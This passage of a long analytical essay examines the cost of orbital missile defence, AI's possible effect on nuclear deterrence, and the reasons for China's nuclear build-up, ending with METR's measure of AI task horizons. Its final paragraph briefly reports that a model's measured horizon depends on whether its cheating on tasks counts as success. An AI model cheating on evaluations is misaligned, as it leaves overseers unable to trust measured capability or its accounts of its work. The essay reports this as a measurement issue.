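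| The same, but software rules out eight decoys | $100,000 | $1.09 million | 4 | $0.37 |

Nine cheap decoys cancel a hundredfold cut in the price of interceptors. Software that recognised eight of them would restore the leader's advantage, so AI might help more by telling decoys from warheads than by making interceptors cheaper. Pimpale suggests using lasers to help the software. A laser pulse would boil off a thin layer of each object's surface, and the vapour would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. Nobody has built such a system, and the rival could respond with heavier decoys, though these would take up room on the missile.

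A country can afford to spend more on hunting nuclear weapons than its rival spends on protecting them if its economy is much larger. The American economy is about twelve times the size of Russia's, so the United States could spend $10 to offset each dollar Russia spends on protection and still use a smaller share of its economy. It could not sustain that ratio against China, whose economy is about two-thirds the size of America's.

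### What interceptors in orbit would cost

The United States is already trying to build such a system. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome. The order called for interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles in the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, while the engines are burning. The missile is then bright and easy to see, and it has not yet released its warheads or decoys, so one hit can stop them all.

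To arrive in time, an interceptor has to be in a low orbit, where it circles the Earth and spends most of its time far from any enemy missile. Stein, Lewis and Lair calculate how many a country would need in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Their results follow from this formula:

N = 4n × sin(L) × (R/r)²

r = v × (b − d) + p

Here n is the number of missiles launched together, L is the highest latitude the system has to cover, R is the Earth's radius, and r is the farthest away an interceptor can be and still help. The distance r depends on the interceptor's speed v, the missile's burn time b, the delay d before the interceptor sets off, and the radius p of the launch area. The formula divides the area of the Earth that the satellites pass over by the area of the circle that each one can defend, then multiplies by n.

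China's densest silo field, at Hami, has 110 silos within a radius of about 25 kilometres. If its missiles burn for 190 seconds and the interceptors set off 30 seconds after launch, the interceptors have 160 seconds to reach them. At 4 kilometres a second they can travel 640 kilometres, so they must start within about 665 kilometres of the field's centre. Only about one interceptor in 248 is that close at any moment, so stopping all 110 missiles, with one interceptor for each, takes about 27,300 interceptors.

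*Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), a separate estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), puts the price of a system matching Trump's order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The interceptors in orbit account for $743 billion of that, and they could engage only ten missiles at once. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the assumptions at length.

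| Estimate | Missiles launched together | Interceptors in orbit | Price of each, including launch | First full set | 20-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, regional adversary | 10, two shots at each | 7,800 | $22 million | $172 billion | $743 billion |
| Stein and colleagues, North Korea | 4 | 5,646 | $4.3 million | $24 billion | About $120 billion |
| Stein and colleagues, Hami field | 110 | 27,319 | $4.3 million | $118 billion | About $590 billion |
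| Stein and colleagues, Russia's Sarmat missiles | 34 | 2,646 | $4.3 million | $11 billion | About $57 billion |
| Pimpale, one missed submarine | 10 | 100,000 | $0.2 million | $20 billion | About $100 billion |

Air resistance brings satellites in these orbits down after about five years. CBO's system would therefore need nearly 1,600 new interceptors a year, or about 30,000 over two decades. The last four rows assume that the owner replaces a fifth of the interceptors every year. Pimpale's $20 billion figure leaves out replacements, and including them makes the 20-year cost five times as high.

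### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they assume different missiles. The four North Korean missiles need far more interceptors each than the Chinese ones because Stein and colleagues gave them a burn time of only 100 seconds, to show how much burn time matters. The figure in the Sarmat row looks low because it allows interceptors to arrive up to 100 seconds after the engines stop. By then, many of the missile's warheads would already be on their way.

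The price of an interceptor matters just as much. Nobody has built these weapons in quantity, and *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) describes a constellation that "does not yet exist". Stein and colleagues deliberately used the lowest price they could find, $1.3 million before launch, from the Brilliant Pebbles program, but they think it unlikely that anyone will achieve it. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton has proposed 2,000 interceptors for $25 billion, or about $12 million each. An existing ship-launched interceptor costs nearly $30 million.

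Launch makes up less than 5 percent of the interceptor cost in CBO's estimate but about 70 percent in Stein and colleagues'. CBO assumed future heavy rockets would launch at $500 per kilogram, while Stein and colleagues used the current commercial price of about $4,200. In 2025 CBO had calculated that cheaper launches could cut older estimates by up to 40 percent, but it also warned that newer threats would probably require many more interceptors (C4ISRNET, 2025).

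This disagreement affects how much AI could save. If AI cut manufacturing costs by 90 percent, CBO's interceptor would fall from $22 million to about $3.2 million. Stein and colleagues' interceptor would fall only from $4.3 million to about $3.1 million, because most of that price is for launch. Both would still cost more than fifteen times Pimpale's $200,000. To reach that figure, the United States would have to start with the lowest published price for the interceptor, cut it by another 90 percent, and pay about a fortieth of what SpaceX now charges for launches.

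The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost about $185 billion. CBO thinks this figure covers a shorter period, and that the Pentagon either plans a smaller system or expects to pay for parts of it from other budgets. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told Congress that outside groups "just take the cost of a legacy system" as their starting point, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). His complaint is reasonable for a new kind of weapon, but the Pentagon has not published the design needed to check its figure.

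The system's purpose is also unsettled. The administration has spoken of defending against Russia and China, while the title of the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) refers to the narrower aims of stopping strikes on the country's leaders and attacks by rogue states. CBO's version could not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

Henry Obering, a retired general, supports building Golden Dome. In *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, Obering (2026) argues that better technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable than in the 1980s, and that missile defences saved many lives in the recent war in the Middle East. A government may well pay more for an interceptor than the enemy paid for the missile if the interceptor saves a city. But most of the missiles in that war had much shorter ranges than the ones Golden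 Dome would have to stop from orbit.

Congress may not pay for the full Golden Dome system. It had approved about $24 billion by May 2026, but in November a Senate committee's draft bill sharply cut a request for another $17 billion (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Guetlein has said that if the boost-phase interceptors prove unaffordable, "we will not go into production" (Defense One, 2026).

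### What the rival could do

Stopping one more missile from the Hami field would take 248 interceptors. If Pimpale's price of $200,000 each is right, they would cost about $50 million, or $250 million over 20 years with replacements. The estimate for each truck-based Midgetman was $88 million in 1982 prices, or roughly $300 million today. At these prices the interceptors would be slightly cheaper than the missile, and Canavan and Teller's claim would become true.

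The rival could then build missiles that burn faster. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a solid-fuel missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if it were only 5 percent heavier. Using 100 seconds instead of 190 in the formula raises the number of interceptors for Hami from about 27,300 to about 130,000. Even at Pimpale's price, stopping each missile would cost about $1.2 billion over 20 years, and the cost ratio would be 4 to 1 in the rival's favour, or 8 to 1 with two shots at each missile. An early study for Reagan's missile defence programme reportedly found that burn time could be cut to 60 seconds with a payload loss of less than 20 percent.

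The leader could recover some of the loss with a faster computer. If it launched its interceptors after 15 seconds instead of 30, it would need about 91,000 interceptors against the fast missiles. But 15 seconds leaves practically no time for a person to decide whether to fire, and the system might shoot at a peaceful space launch.

Stein and colleagues describe other countermeasures. The rival could launch cheap, unarmed missiles to use up the interceptors. It could also give each warhead its own small rocket, so that a hit late in the flight destroys only one warhead. Russia tested this in 2017. Decoys that a missile releases in space don't fool boost-phase interceptors, but a dummy missile with a real engine might.

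The rival could also attack the interceptors. At an earlier briefing, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It Would Take Thousands*, Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, and David Mosher of RAND agreed that a boost-phase defence would need at least 1,000 interceptors, and that their low orbits would leave them vulnerable to short-range missiles. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that the cost ratio favoured small ground-launched missiles over undefended Brilliant Pebbles by about 40 to 1. The anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have tested probably cost much more than those in the study.

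Pimpale answers some of this by arguing that the interceptors would face only the few missiles that survived a first strike, and that most anti-satellite weapons would be gone by then too. If a first strike destroys 95 percent of the rival's missiles, the rival has to build 20 more for one more to survive. At $300 million each, that is $6 billion, more than it would cost to stop one missile from the Hami field even at Stein and colleagues' prices.

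That calculation depends on the first strike working. If better hiding raised the survival rate from 5 to 20 percent, the rival would have four times as many missiles left without building any. The surviving weapons might also be the hardest to intercept. A submarine that survives the strike can fire about one missile a minute from the same place, and each shot uses up interceptors in range. By Pimpale's rule of thumb, each extra missile in such a salvo requires another 10,000 interceptors, which cost about $2 billion. That rule seems too pessimistic compared with Stein and colleagues' formula, so Pimpale may have overestimated the number of interceptors and underestimated their price.

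### Russia's response to missile defence

Russia has already reacted to American missile defence. In March 2018 President Putin presented five new weapons, and Russia announced or used two more by the end of 2024. Ahmed (2025), in a chapter of *On the Horizon*, explains that Russia wanted these weapons to get past American and European missile defences and counter American precision weapons. Russia was probably reacting mostly to what the American system might become, as with its earlier objections to missile defence.

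Avangard is a warhead that glides through the upper atmosphere and changes direction, which makes it very hard to intercept late in its flight. But Pimpale notes that the Sarmat missile can carry only three Avangards, compared with 16 ordinary warheads. Avangard also begins its flight on an ordinary rocket, so interceptors in orbit could still attack it during the boost phase.

Two of the other weapons avoid that danger by staying out of space. Burevestnik, the nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia tested in 2025, flies slower than sound and could in theory approach from any direction. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, travels at about 110 kilometres an hour. It would take more than two days to cross 6,000 kilometres of ocean, but retaliation doesn't have to be quick to deter an attack. Pimpale considers Poseidon the least credible of the new weapons, because nobody has confirmed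 that it works and a first strike would probably destroy most of the submarines that carry it.

Only the shorter-range weapons have been used in combat, and they have performed poorly. In March 2023 Russia fired six Kinzhal missiles at Ukraine in a barrage of 81, and Ahmed finds they gave it no additional tactical advantage. Two months later, Ukraine reported shooting down several Kinzhals with American Patriot interceptors, although Russia had called the missile practically invincible. Ukraine said it also intercepted both Tsirkon missiles that Russia fired at Kyiv in March 2024, while Russia said they hit their targets. These results don't show how well Avangard or Burevestnik would work, because Patriot defends small areas against missiles that are already close.

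Russia doesn't publish what these weapons cost. ICAN estimates that Russia spent $43 billion on its entire nuclear force from 2021 to 2025, so if that is right, the new weapons cost less than that over those years. The interceptors in CBO's analysis would cost about $37 billion a year on average. Russian wages are lower, and some development took place before 2021, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Russia can stay ahead of American missile defence for much less than the defence costs.

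Russia may have spent more than it needed to. It already had enough missiles to overwhelm any defence the United States was likely to build soon, and it could have added cheap decoys or more warheads. The new weapons also gave Putin something to threaten the West with, although Ahmed finds that using them in Ukraine did not stop Western aid. A cost-exchange ratio can identify the cheapest response, but a government may choose a different one.

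### Which costs AI can lower

The accounts of the two rocket companies give a rough limit on the savings from automating office work. If AI made all their research and administration free, manufacturing and launch would still cost 31 to 51 percent of what the companies spend now, which is a two- or threefold saving. A tenfold saving would also require manufacturing and launch to become 68 to 80 percent cheaper.

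Mass production would also lower some of the same costs without AI. A company that spends $1 billion designing an interceptor and builds ten must add $100 million to the price of each. If it builds 100,000, it adds only $10,000, so free design work would hardly change the price. AI would save a larger share of the cost of systems that a country builds in small numbers, such as early-warning satellites and submarines.

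| Cost | What AI could do | What would still limit savings |
|---|---|---|
| Design and software | Do most of the work | The number of experiments engineers can run |
| Compliance and test documents | Write and check most of them | Officials who have to approve them |
| Specialised components | Cut development costs | Expensive sensors and chips |
| Assembly | Help to plan production | Skills that workers learn by practice |
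| Flight tests | Choose better tests and analyse the results | Rockets, test ranges and realistic targets |
| Launch | Help to design lighter satellites | Fuel, rockets and the price launch companies charge |
| Silos | Little | Concrete, steel and manual labour |

AI can't reduce the cost of silos, which limits the total saving. Pimpale expects the price of an American ground-based interceptor to fall 23-fold, from $70 million to about $3 million, but each one sits in a silo that costs about $21 million. The combined cost would fall less than fourfold, from about $91 million to $24 million. Pimpale suggests keeping several interceptors at each site to share the cost. AI also wouldn't make it much cheaper for a rival to respond by digging silos for its missiles.

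Launch prices depend on competition as well as engineering. SpaceX reportedly spent as little as $15 million on a Falcon 9 launch in 2024, or about $860 per kilogram, but it charged customers $74 million in 2026. If rockets become cheaper to launch, the Pentagon might therefore pay almost the same price unless another company competes for the contract.

There is still no evidence that AI has lowered the price of military hardware. The price of the ship-launched SM-3 Block IIA interceptor rose from about $27 million before 2025 to $29.9 million for 2027, while AI progressed very quickly. This isn't strong evidence against Pimpale's argument, because the design is old and the price partly reflects demand. A better test would follow the price of a component, such as a star tracker, while its quality and the number sold stayed about the same. If the price fell tenfold as manufacturers adopted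 AI, mass production could not explain the drop.

The US Space Force has awarded 12 companies contracts worth $3.2 billion in total for work on orbital interceptors, which it wants to demonstrate by 2028. The companies' bids for the first large orders will be the best available test of Pimpale's $100,000 manufacturing price. It would also help to know how many flight tests each company needed, since an interceptor that AI designed in a week may still take years to prove reliable against a target that behaves like a real missile.

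Prices in the rival's country matter as much. Pimpale puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. If it stays that short, Chinese engineers could soon use similar tools to design faster-burning missiles and cheaper decoys. Russia and North Korea have no comparable AI industry, so the assumption that a lagging country keeps paying the old prices is more plausible for them. But they could use freely available models, and designing a dummy missile with rudimentary guidance doesn't require the best model.

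## Why China's arsenal is growing

China kept a small nuclear force for more than fifty years, then began expanding it quickly around 2020. A good explanation has to account for both the restraint and the change. Bracken suggested in a 2020 study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute that AI might already be one cause. Researchers discovered China's new silo fields a year later.

### From 75 warheads to 620

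China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. By 1975 it had about 75 warheads, and it did not field a missile that could reach the continental United States until 1981. American intelligence agencies repeatedly expected it to build faster than it did. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) compares past American forecasts with later estimates and is the source of most of the figures in the table. Bracken cites the May 2019 figure.

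| Source and date | Warheads at the time | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1984 | 150–360 | More than 800 by 1994 | Far too high |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1999 | – | More than 460 by 2020 | About twice the 2020 estimate |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, May 2019 | – | Double within a decade | Roughly doubled by 2022 |
| Defense Department, 2020 | Low 200s | – | – |
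| Defense Department, 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 | Later reports left the forecast out |
| Defense Department, 2025 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 | Not yet known |

After decades of overestimates, the 2019 forecast was too low. Part of the jump between 2020 and 2022 may be warheads that already existed but that American intelligence had missed, since SIPRI had already counted 260 in 2016.

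In March 2020 China began digging three silo fields in its northern deserts, and researchers found them in satellite images the following year. Yumen has 120 silos, Hami 110 and Yulin 90, spaced about three kilometres apart. China is also building 30 silos for its older liquid-fuelled missile, the DF-5, in mountains farther south and east. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, a table by Kristensen and colleagues, lists 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, of which about 343 are silos and 132 are trucks.

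China's warhead count has grown more slowly recently. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimated about 600 warheads in March 2025, and the current figure is 620. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 75 a year. The current figure is not fully independent of the Pentagon's. Kristensen and colleagues can't reproduce the Pentagon's total from the forces they can see unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

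China has also resumed long-range tests over the Pacific. In September 2024 it fired a DF-31B, the type of missile it built the new silos for, from Hainan island. It warned the United States and France beforehand, but not Japan or the Philippines. On 6 July 2026 a submarine fired what was probably a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres. The navy had apparently already replaced the JL-2 with a longer-range missile, so the launch may have been intended as much to send a message as to test the missile.

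### Why a small force was enough for so long

For most of its nuclear history, China could not be sure it would be able to retaliate after a first strike. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, explains that China relied on "first strike uncertainty", in which an attacker can't be confident of destroying all of its target's weapons. That doubt can deter an attack if it is large enough, even if the defender isn't certain that its weapons would survive.

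*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how uncertain China's ability to retaliate was. The model simulated a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. China was especially vulnerable in 2000, before it had truck-mounted, solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles. Even in 2010, its ability to retaliate was far from assured.

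A calculation with invented numbers shows how counterforce and missile defence work together. If China has 20 missiles and each has a 5 percent chance of surviving a first strike, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If missile defences then stop nine out of ten survivors, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 10 percent. With 400 missiles and the same odds, that chance rises to 87 percent. A state can therefore restore its ability to retaliate by building more missiles, even if it gets no better at hiding them.

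Wu's results suggest that vulnerability alone does not explain the build-up. China's arsenal was more vulnerable in 2000 than in 2010, but China did not expand it rapidly until about 2020. Either its leaders became less willing to accept doubt about whether the arsenal would survive an American attack, or they came to think that such an attack was more likely.

### Money, factories and plutonium

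China's economy grew very fast in the 1990s and 2000s but its arsenal did not, so wealth does not appear to set the pace. *China's misunderstood nuclear expansion* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) puts the arsenal at some 220 weapons in 2020, little changed from previous decades.

China had the plutonium for its present arsenal for roughly thirty years before using it, so it was not waiting for nuclear material either. It reportedly stopped producing plutonium for weapons in the mid-1980s, although the Pentagon puts the end of large-scale production in the early 1990s. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. Together with its enriched uranium, that could be enough for about 1,000 warheads.

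Industrial capacity helps explain how quickly the buildup went once it had begun. Few countries could dig about 350 silos at the same time. CNN reported in 2025 that sites connected with missile production and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, had expanded by 21 million square feet (about two square kilometres) since early 2020. But most of this expansion followed the decision to build more missiles, so it can't have caused that decision.

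Plutonium may become a limit after 2030. By some estimates, two new reactors at Xiapu, on the south-east coast, could supply more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. That would be enough for over 100 warheads a year at a little under 3 kilograms each, the amount implied by the estimate of 1,000 warheads. China says the reactors are for civilian use only, and the first was probably still being tested in early 2025. Other countries have had serious trouble running reactors of this type.

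### Signs that China feared for its ability to retaliate

A state that fears losing its second strike has reason to spend money on hiding its weapons, early warning and ways past missile defences, and China has spent on all three. It has built new bases for mobile launchers and probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. Its newer submarine missile, the JL-3, can fly more than 9,000 kilometres, which lets submarines threaten more targets from guarded waters near home. In 2021 China tested a glide vehicle that travelled nearly 35,000 kilometres, probably entering orbit on the way. Such a weapon could approach the United States from a direction that US missile defences don't face.

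Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that American strategic weapons could put strong pressure on China to enlarge its forces or adopt launch on warning. Five years later, China was digging the silos. Because their warning came first, it counts for more than an explanation worked out afterwards. Talmadge (2019), in *China and nuclear weapons*, also judged, before the silo fields were discovered, that China was mostly trying to make its force more survivable.

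*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) gives the most detailed account of Chinese thinking, using Chinese-language materials to follow China's debates about nuclear strategy. It finds that Chinese strategists increasingly believe American non-nuclear weapons threaten China's nuclear forces. Many also fear that the United States would use a small nuclear weapon in a war, because it has developed lower-yield warheads and the balance of conventional forces in the region has shifted.

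Fravel and colleagues call this security dilemma "entangled" because conventional and nuclear weapons affect each other. As China builds more ships and conventional missiles, the United States puts more emphasis on limited nuclear options, and China responds by strengthening its nuclear force. The study found limited evidence that China had changed its nuclear strategy. Its main weakness is that it relies on the published arguments of experts, who may be defending decisions that leaders made for other reasons.

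American policy worried Chinese experts because the United States has long avoided saying whether it accepts that China can retaliate. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote a Chinese complaint that if Washington cannot answer "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?", something must be seriously wrong with the relationship. If the United States wanted to keep the option of destroying most of China's nuclear force, it made sense for China to build a larger one.

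A state concerned only with retaliation would have better uses for some of the money China is spending on its nuclear forces. China has given about 20 bombers a nuclear role, although they would be easy targets on the ground and can't reach the continental United States without help. It keeps building a type of submarine that is reportedly noisy. Its new DF-5 silos will hold liquid-fuelled missiles, which are probably less survivable than solid-fuelled ones.

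### Why build silos that satellites can see

China's silos have one advantage over mobile launchers if search technology is improving. A mobile launcher survives mainly by hiding, so it loses most of its protection if a rival learns to find it. Satellites photographed the silos before China had even finished them, so their locations were never secret and better software for finding missiles doesn't make them more vulnerable.

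Silos protect the rest of the force by using up the enemy's warheads. If the United States aimed two warheads at each of the 320 new silos, it would need 640. Fetter and Sankaran's lowest estimate for a mobile launcher was about a dozen warheads, so attacking all 132 of China's truck-mounted intercontinental missiles would take another 1,584. That makes 2,224 in total, and the United States has only about 1,770 deployed. Without the new silos, it would have enough for the trucks, but few would be left to deter Russia. The United States could make up the shortfall by loading stored warheads, so the protection isn't permanent.

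Empty silos can do this too if the attacker doesn't know they are empty, like the empty shelters in the American plan for the MX missile. As many as two-thirds of the new silos may have been empty in 2025, going by the Pentagon's count of loaded ones. How well this works depends on whether American intelligence can tell which silos are empty. The silo fields are also out of range of American conventional cruise missiles, so destroying them would probably require nuclear weapons.

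Launch on warning would make the silos even more useful, because crews can fire the new missiles without first fueling them or driving them anywhere. If an incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the warning takes four minutes to reach a command centre, leaders have about 26 minutes to decide and have crews fire.

Kristensen and colleagues describe a November 2021 exercise in which a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. It's unclear from the report of the exercise whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear. Kristensen and colleagues don't take such drills as proof of a formal change in policy, since China may only want the option of firing quickly in a crisis. Chinese officials have also said publicly that launch on warning would violate China's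 promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

In 2018 and 2019, before the silo fields became public, Chinese military experts debated how to make land-based missiles more survivable. Most were associated with the Rocket Force's engineering university. Some stressed the benefits of mobile missiles, while others wanted a mixture of road, rail and silo basing and urged China to speed up work on silos. The debate is good evidence that at least some military experts saw silos as a way to protect missiles.

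Frank Kendall, then the US air force secretary, suggested that hundreds more intercontinental missiles would amount to a first-strike capability, whatever China intended. That isn't true yet, because 320 missiles with one warhead each could not destroy all 400 of America's land-based missiles, or any of its submarines at sea. Fravel and colleagues warn in their essay on the expansion that inferring motives from weapons alone encourages worst-case assumptions, partly because Americans tend to expect China to think as they do.

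### Xi Jinping and the Rocket Force

Domestic politics may explain the timing of China's buildup. In the late 1980s, Chinese military scholars called for short-range nuclear weapons, early-warning satellites and some ability to attack enemy missiles, but the leaders of the time didn't adopt their proposals. Since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, China has launched the satellites, and the Pentagon believes it is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons. Military advisers had sought some of these capabilities for decades but lacked a leader willing to approve them.

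Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the fullest argument of this kind in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024). Zhao argues that China's leaders see a larger arsenal as a sign of national strength that will make Washington accept China's rise. In Zhao's account, they care about the arsenal's political effect at least as much as the number of warheads they would need to retaliate. That could explain the bombers and the old-fashioned missiles, which add to China's standing as a great power even if they add little to the arsenal's survivability.

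In a Foreign Affairs essay, Zhao also describes the nuclear programme as in a sense a reaction to the threats China perceives, above all American power. Hesser combines similar motives in *A Dragon in Sheep's Clothing*, attributing China's posture to a fear of falling behind in technology and a habit of copying other nuclear powers.

Such arguments are hard to test because Xi has said little. In 2022 he told the Communist Party's congress that China should "establish a strong system for strategic deterrence", but did not say how large that system should be. China says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires, but it has never defined that minimum. It calls the Pentagon's reports exaggerated, but has not denied building the silo fields.

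There is less evidence that the military pushed the build-up on China's leaders. In *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance*, a summary of a December 2025 workshop at Lawrence Livermore, Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues report that the armed forces heavily influence China's modernisation plans, but civilian leaders heavily shape nuclear policy.

The Rocket Force has also been unreliable. Xi's government removed its commander and several other senior officers in July 2023 after a corruption investigation. Early the next year, news outlets reported that American intelligence had found some silo lids didn't work well enough for the missiles to launch effectively. In April and May 2024, satellite pictures showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to hide repairs.

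Central control had let China build quickly, but serious faults had gone unnoticed as a result. Warhead growth slowed at about the time of these problems, as we would expect if the domestic explanation were right. However, the Rocket Force doesn't make the warheads, and China may have seen no reason to hurry while silos were under repair.

### Taiwan and relations with Washington

China is not trying to match the United States warhead for warhead. Between 2016 and 2026, the usable American stockpile fell by 800 warheads while China's more than doubled. Even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be only about a third of the total American or Russian arsenal (Breaking Defense, 2025). If China is reacting to the United States, it must be reacting to the quality of American weapons or the likelihood of war.

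The prospect of a war over Taiwan could explain both the build-up and its timing. Defense Priorities (2022), an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that China wants to secure its second strike so that Washington can't coerce it over the island. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, also ties the build-up to Taiwan and to Xi's goal of "national rejuvenation". A more aggressive version is the "nuclear shield", in which China uses its arsenal to keep the United States out of a war that China starts.

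Taiwan alone can't explain a change around 2020, because it has been central to Chinese military planning since the 1990s. But China's view of the nuclear danger in a war over Taiwan had changed. The Pentagon later reported that by late 2018 some in China had begun to worry that the United States would use low-yield nuclear weapons against an invasion fleet. Washington also announced in 2018 that it would leave the treaty banning intermediate-range land-based missiles, which opened the way for new American missiles in Asia. A few months later, the Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that China would double its arsenal.

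The order of events fits this explanation, but planning for three silo fields probably took more than a year, so China may have made the main decision before the events of 2018 and 2019. Those events could then have made it build faster or on a larger scale. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also identifies American decisions as the key influence on China's nuclear posture, and names missile defence plans as a current example.

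Evidence for the nuclear shield is mixed. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile with a range of 4,000 kilometres that can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead. Kristensen and colleagues assume that roughly a third have a nuclear role. These missiles would be useful in a regional war but do little to threaten retaliation against American cities. But Chinese writing rarely discusses a nuclear shield directly, and China shows little sign of planning its nuclear and conventional forces more closely together.

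The future size of China's arsenal should help to separate the motives for its growth. The Livermore workshop suggested four standards that China might be using to decide how many warheads are enough: secure retaliation, keeping other countries out of a conventional war, great-power status, and deterring a regional nuclear war. To put one warhead in every new silo, China would need roughly 170 more than it has made for those silos so far, which would bring its arsenal to nearly 800. If it stopped there, secure retaliation would be the most convincing motive. If it continued well past 1,000 and added low-yield weapons for the DF-26 missile, that would suggest it was preparing for a regional nuclear war or wanted to keep other countries out of a conventional one.

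### How much of the build-up AI explains

Bracken wrote that the forecast doubling "may reflect" an understanding in Beijing of how effective AI-directed searches had become. He reasoned that China, as a leader in the relevant technologies, would have recognised the danger to its own missiles. But he cited no Chinese official or document.

Some evidence is consistent with his suggestion. Silos are a reasonable precaution for a state that expects its truck-mounted missiles to become easier to find. The Pentagon's 2022 report on China listed American space surveillance, missile defence, precision weapons and cyberattacks among Beijing's concerns about its ability to retaliate. AI makes surveillance satellites more useful, so a Chinese planner worried about those satellites would have reason to worry about AI too.

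China's continued investment in mobile missiles counts against the idea that fear of AI is driving its build-up. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an influential text from China's National Defence University, says that mobile missiles should be the "main direction" of modernisation and that silos can complement them. China would be unlikely to teach its officers this if it were convinced that AI would soon expose its mobile missiles. Chinese experts have also worried longer and more prominently about missile defence than about any other threat to their country's ability to retaliate. In 2015, when Cunningham and Fravel predicted pressure for a larger force, most of the AI progress that now worries strategists had not yet happened.

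Chinese scholars do write about AI and insecurity. An essay from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says the Chinese-American competition in AI has many features of a security dilemma. But the essay is about the rivalry in general, and fear of losing that competition is different from fear that software will find China's missiles.

The case that AI started the build-up is weak. It rests on a plausible motive and roughly matching timing, but missile defence, precision weapons and worsening relations with Washington explain the same events and appear much more often in Chinese writing. Public sources can't rule AI out, because an assessment of how easily the United States could find Chinese launchers would be one of China's most closely guarded secrets. In 2026 Perry World House still described China's reasons for expanding its arsenal as uncertain.

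AI could matter more to what China does next. Arroyo and colleagues report that after six years of building, Chinese leaders still appear to think the United States could destroy their nuclear forces in a first strike. The DF-61, a new truck-mounted intercontinental missile, is now entering service. If China buys many, it presumably still expects missile trucks to be able to hide. If it buys only a few and relies more on silos and launch on warning, Bracken's explanation will look stronger than it did in 2020.

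## Whether states can adapt as fast as AI improves

A state that fears better tracking needs to deploy countermeasures before the tracking works. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly the threatened states adapt. If the advantage arrives first, those states are vulnerable until their countermeasures are ready.

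A short formula shows what determines the length of the window. Start counting when one state makes a breakthrough in finding or intercepting its rival's weapons. Let s be the time it needs to turn the breakthrough into a working system, d the time before the rival notices, and h the time the rival then needs to field an answer. The window lasts:

W = d + h − s

If W is negative, the rival's response is ready before the breakthrough is deployed, and no window opens. Suppose the breakthrough is a cheap interceptor that takes four years to put into orbit in large numbers. The rival sees the first launches after a year and builds more missiles in two and a half years, so it is ready six months early. Now suppose the breakthrough is software that goes into use within six months. The rival doesn't learn of it for three years, then hangs netting over its roads in six months. Netting is a faster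 response than building missiles, but the rival's launchers are still exposed for three years because it learned of the software so late.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the human time to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025.

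The best AI models can complete increasingly long tasks, measured by how long the tasks take a person, and that length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, could complete tasks of about 12 hours. Cotra predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

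The rate of doubling is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Scoring rules also affect the horizon. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

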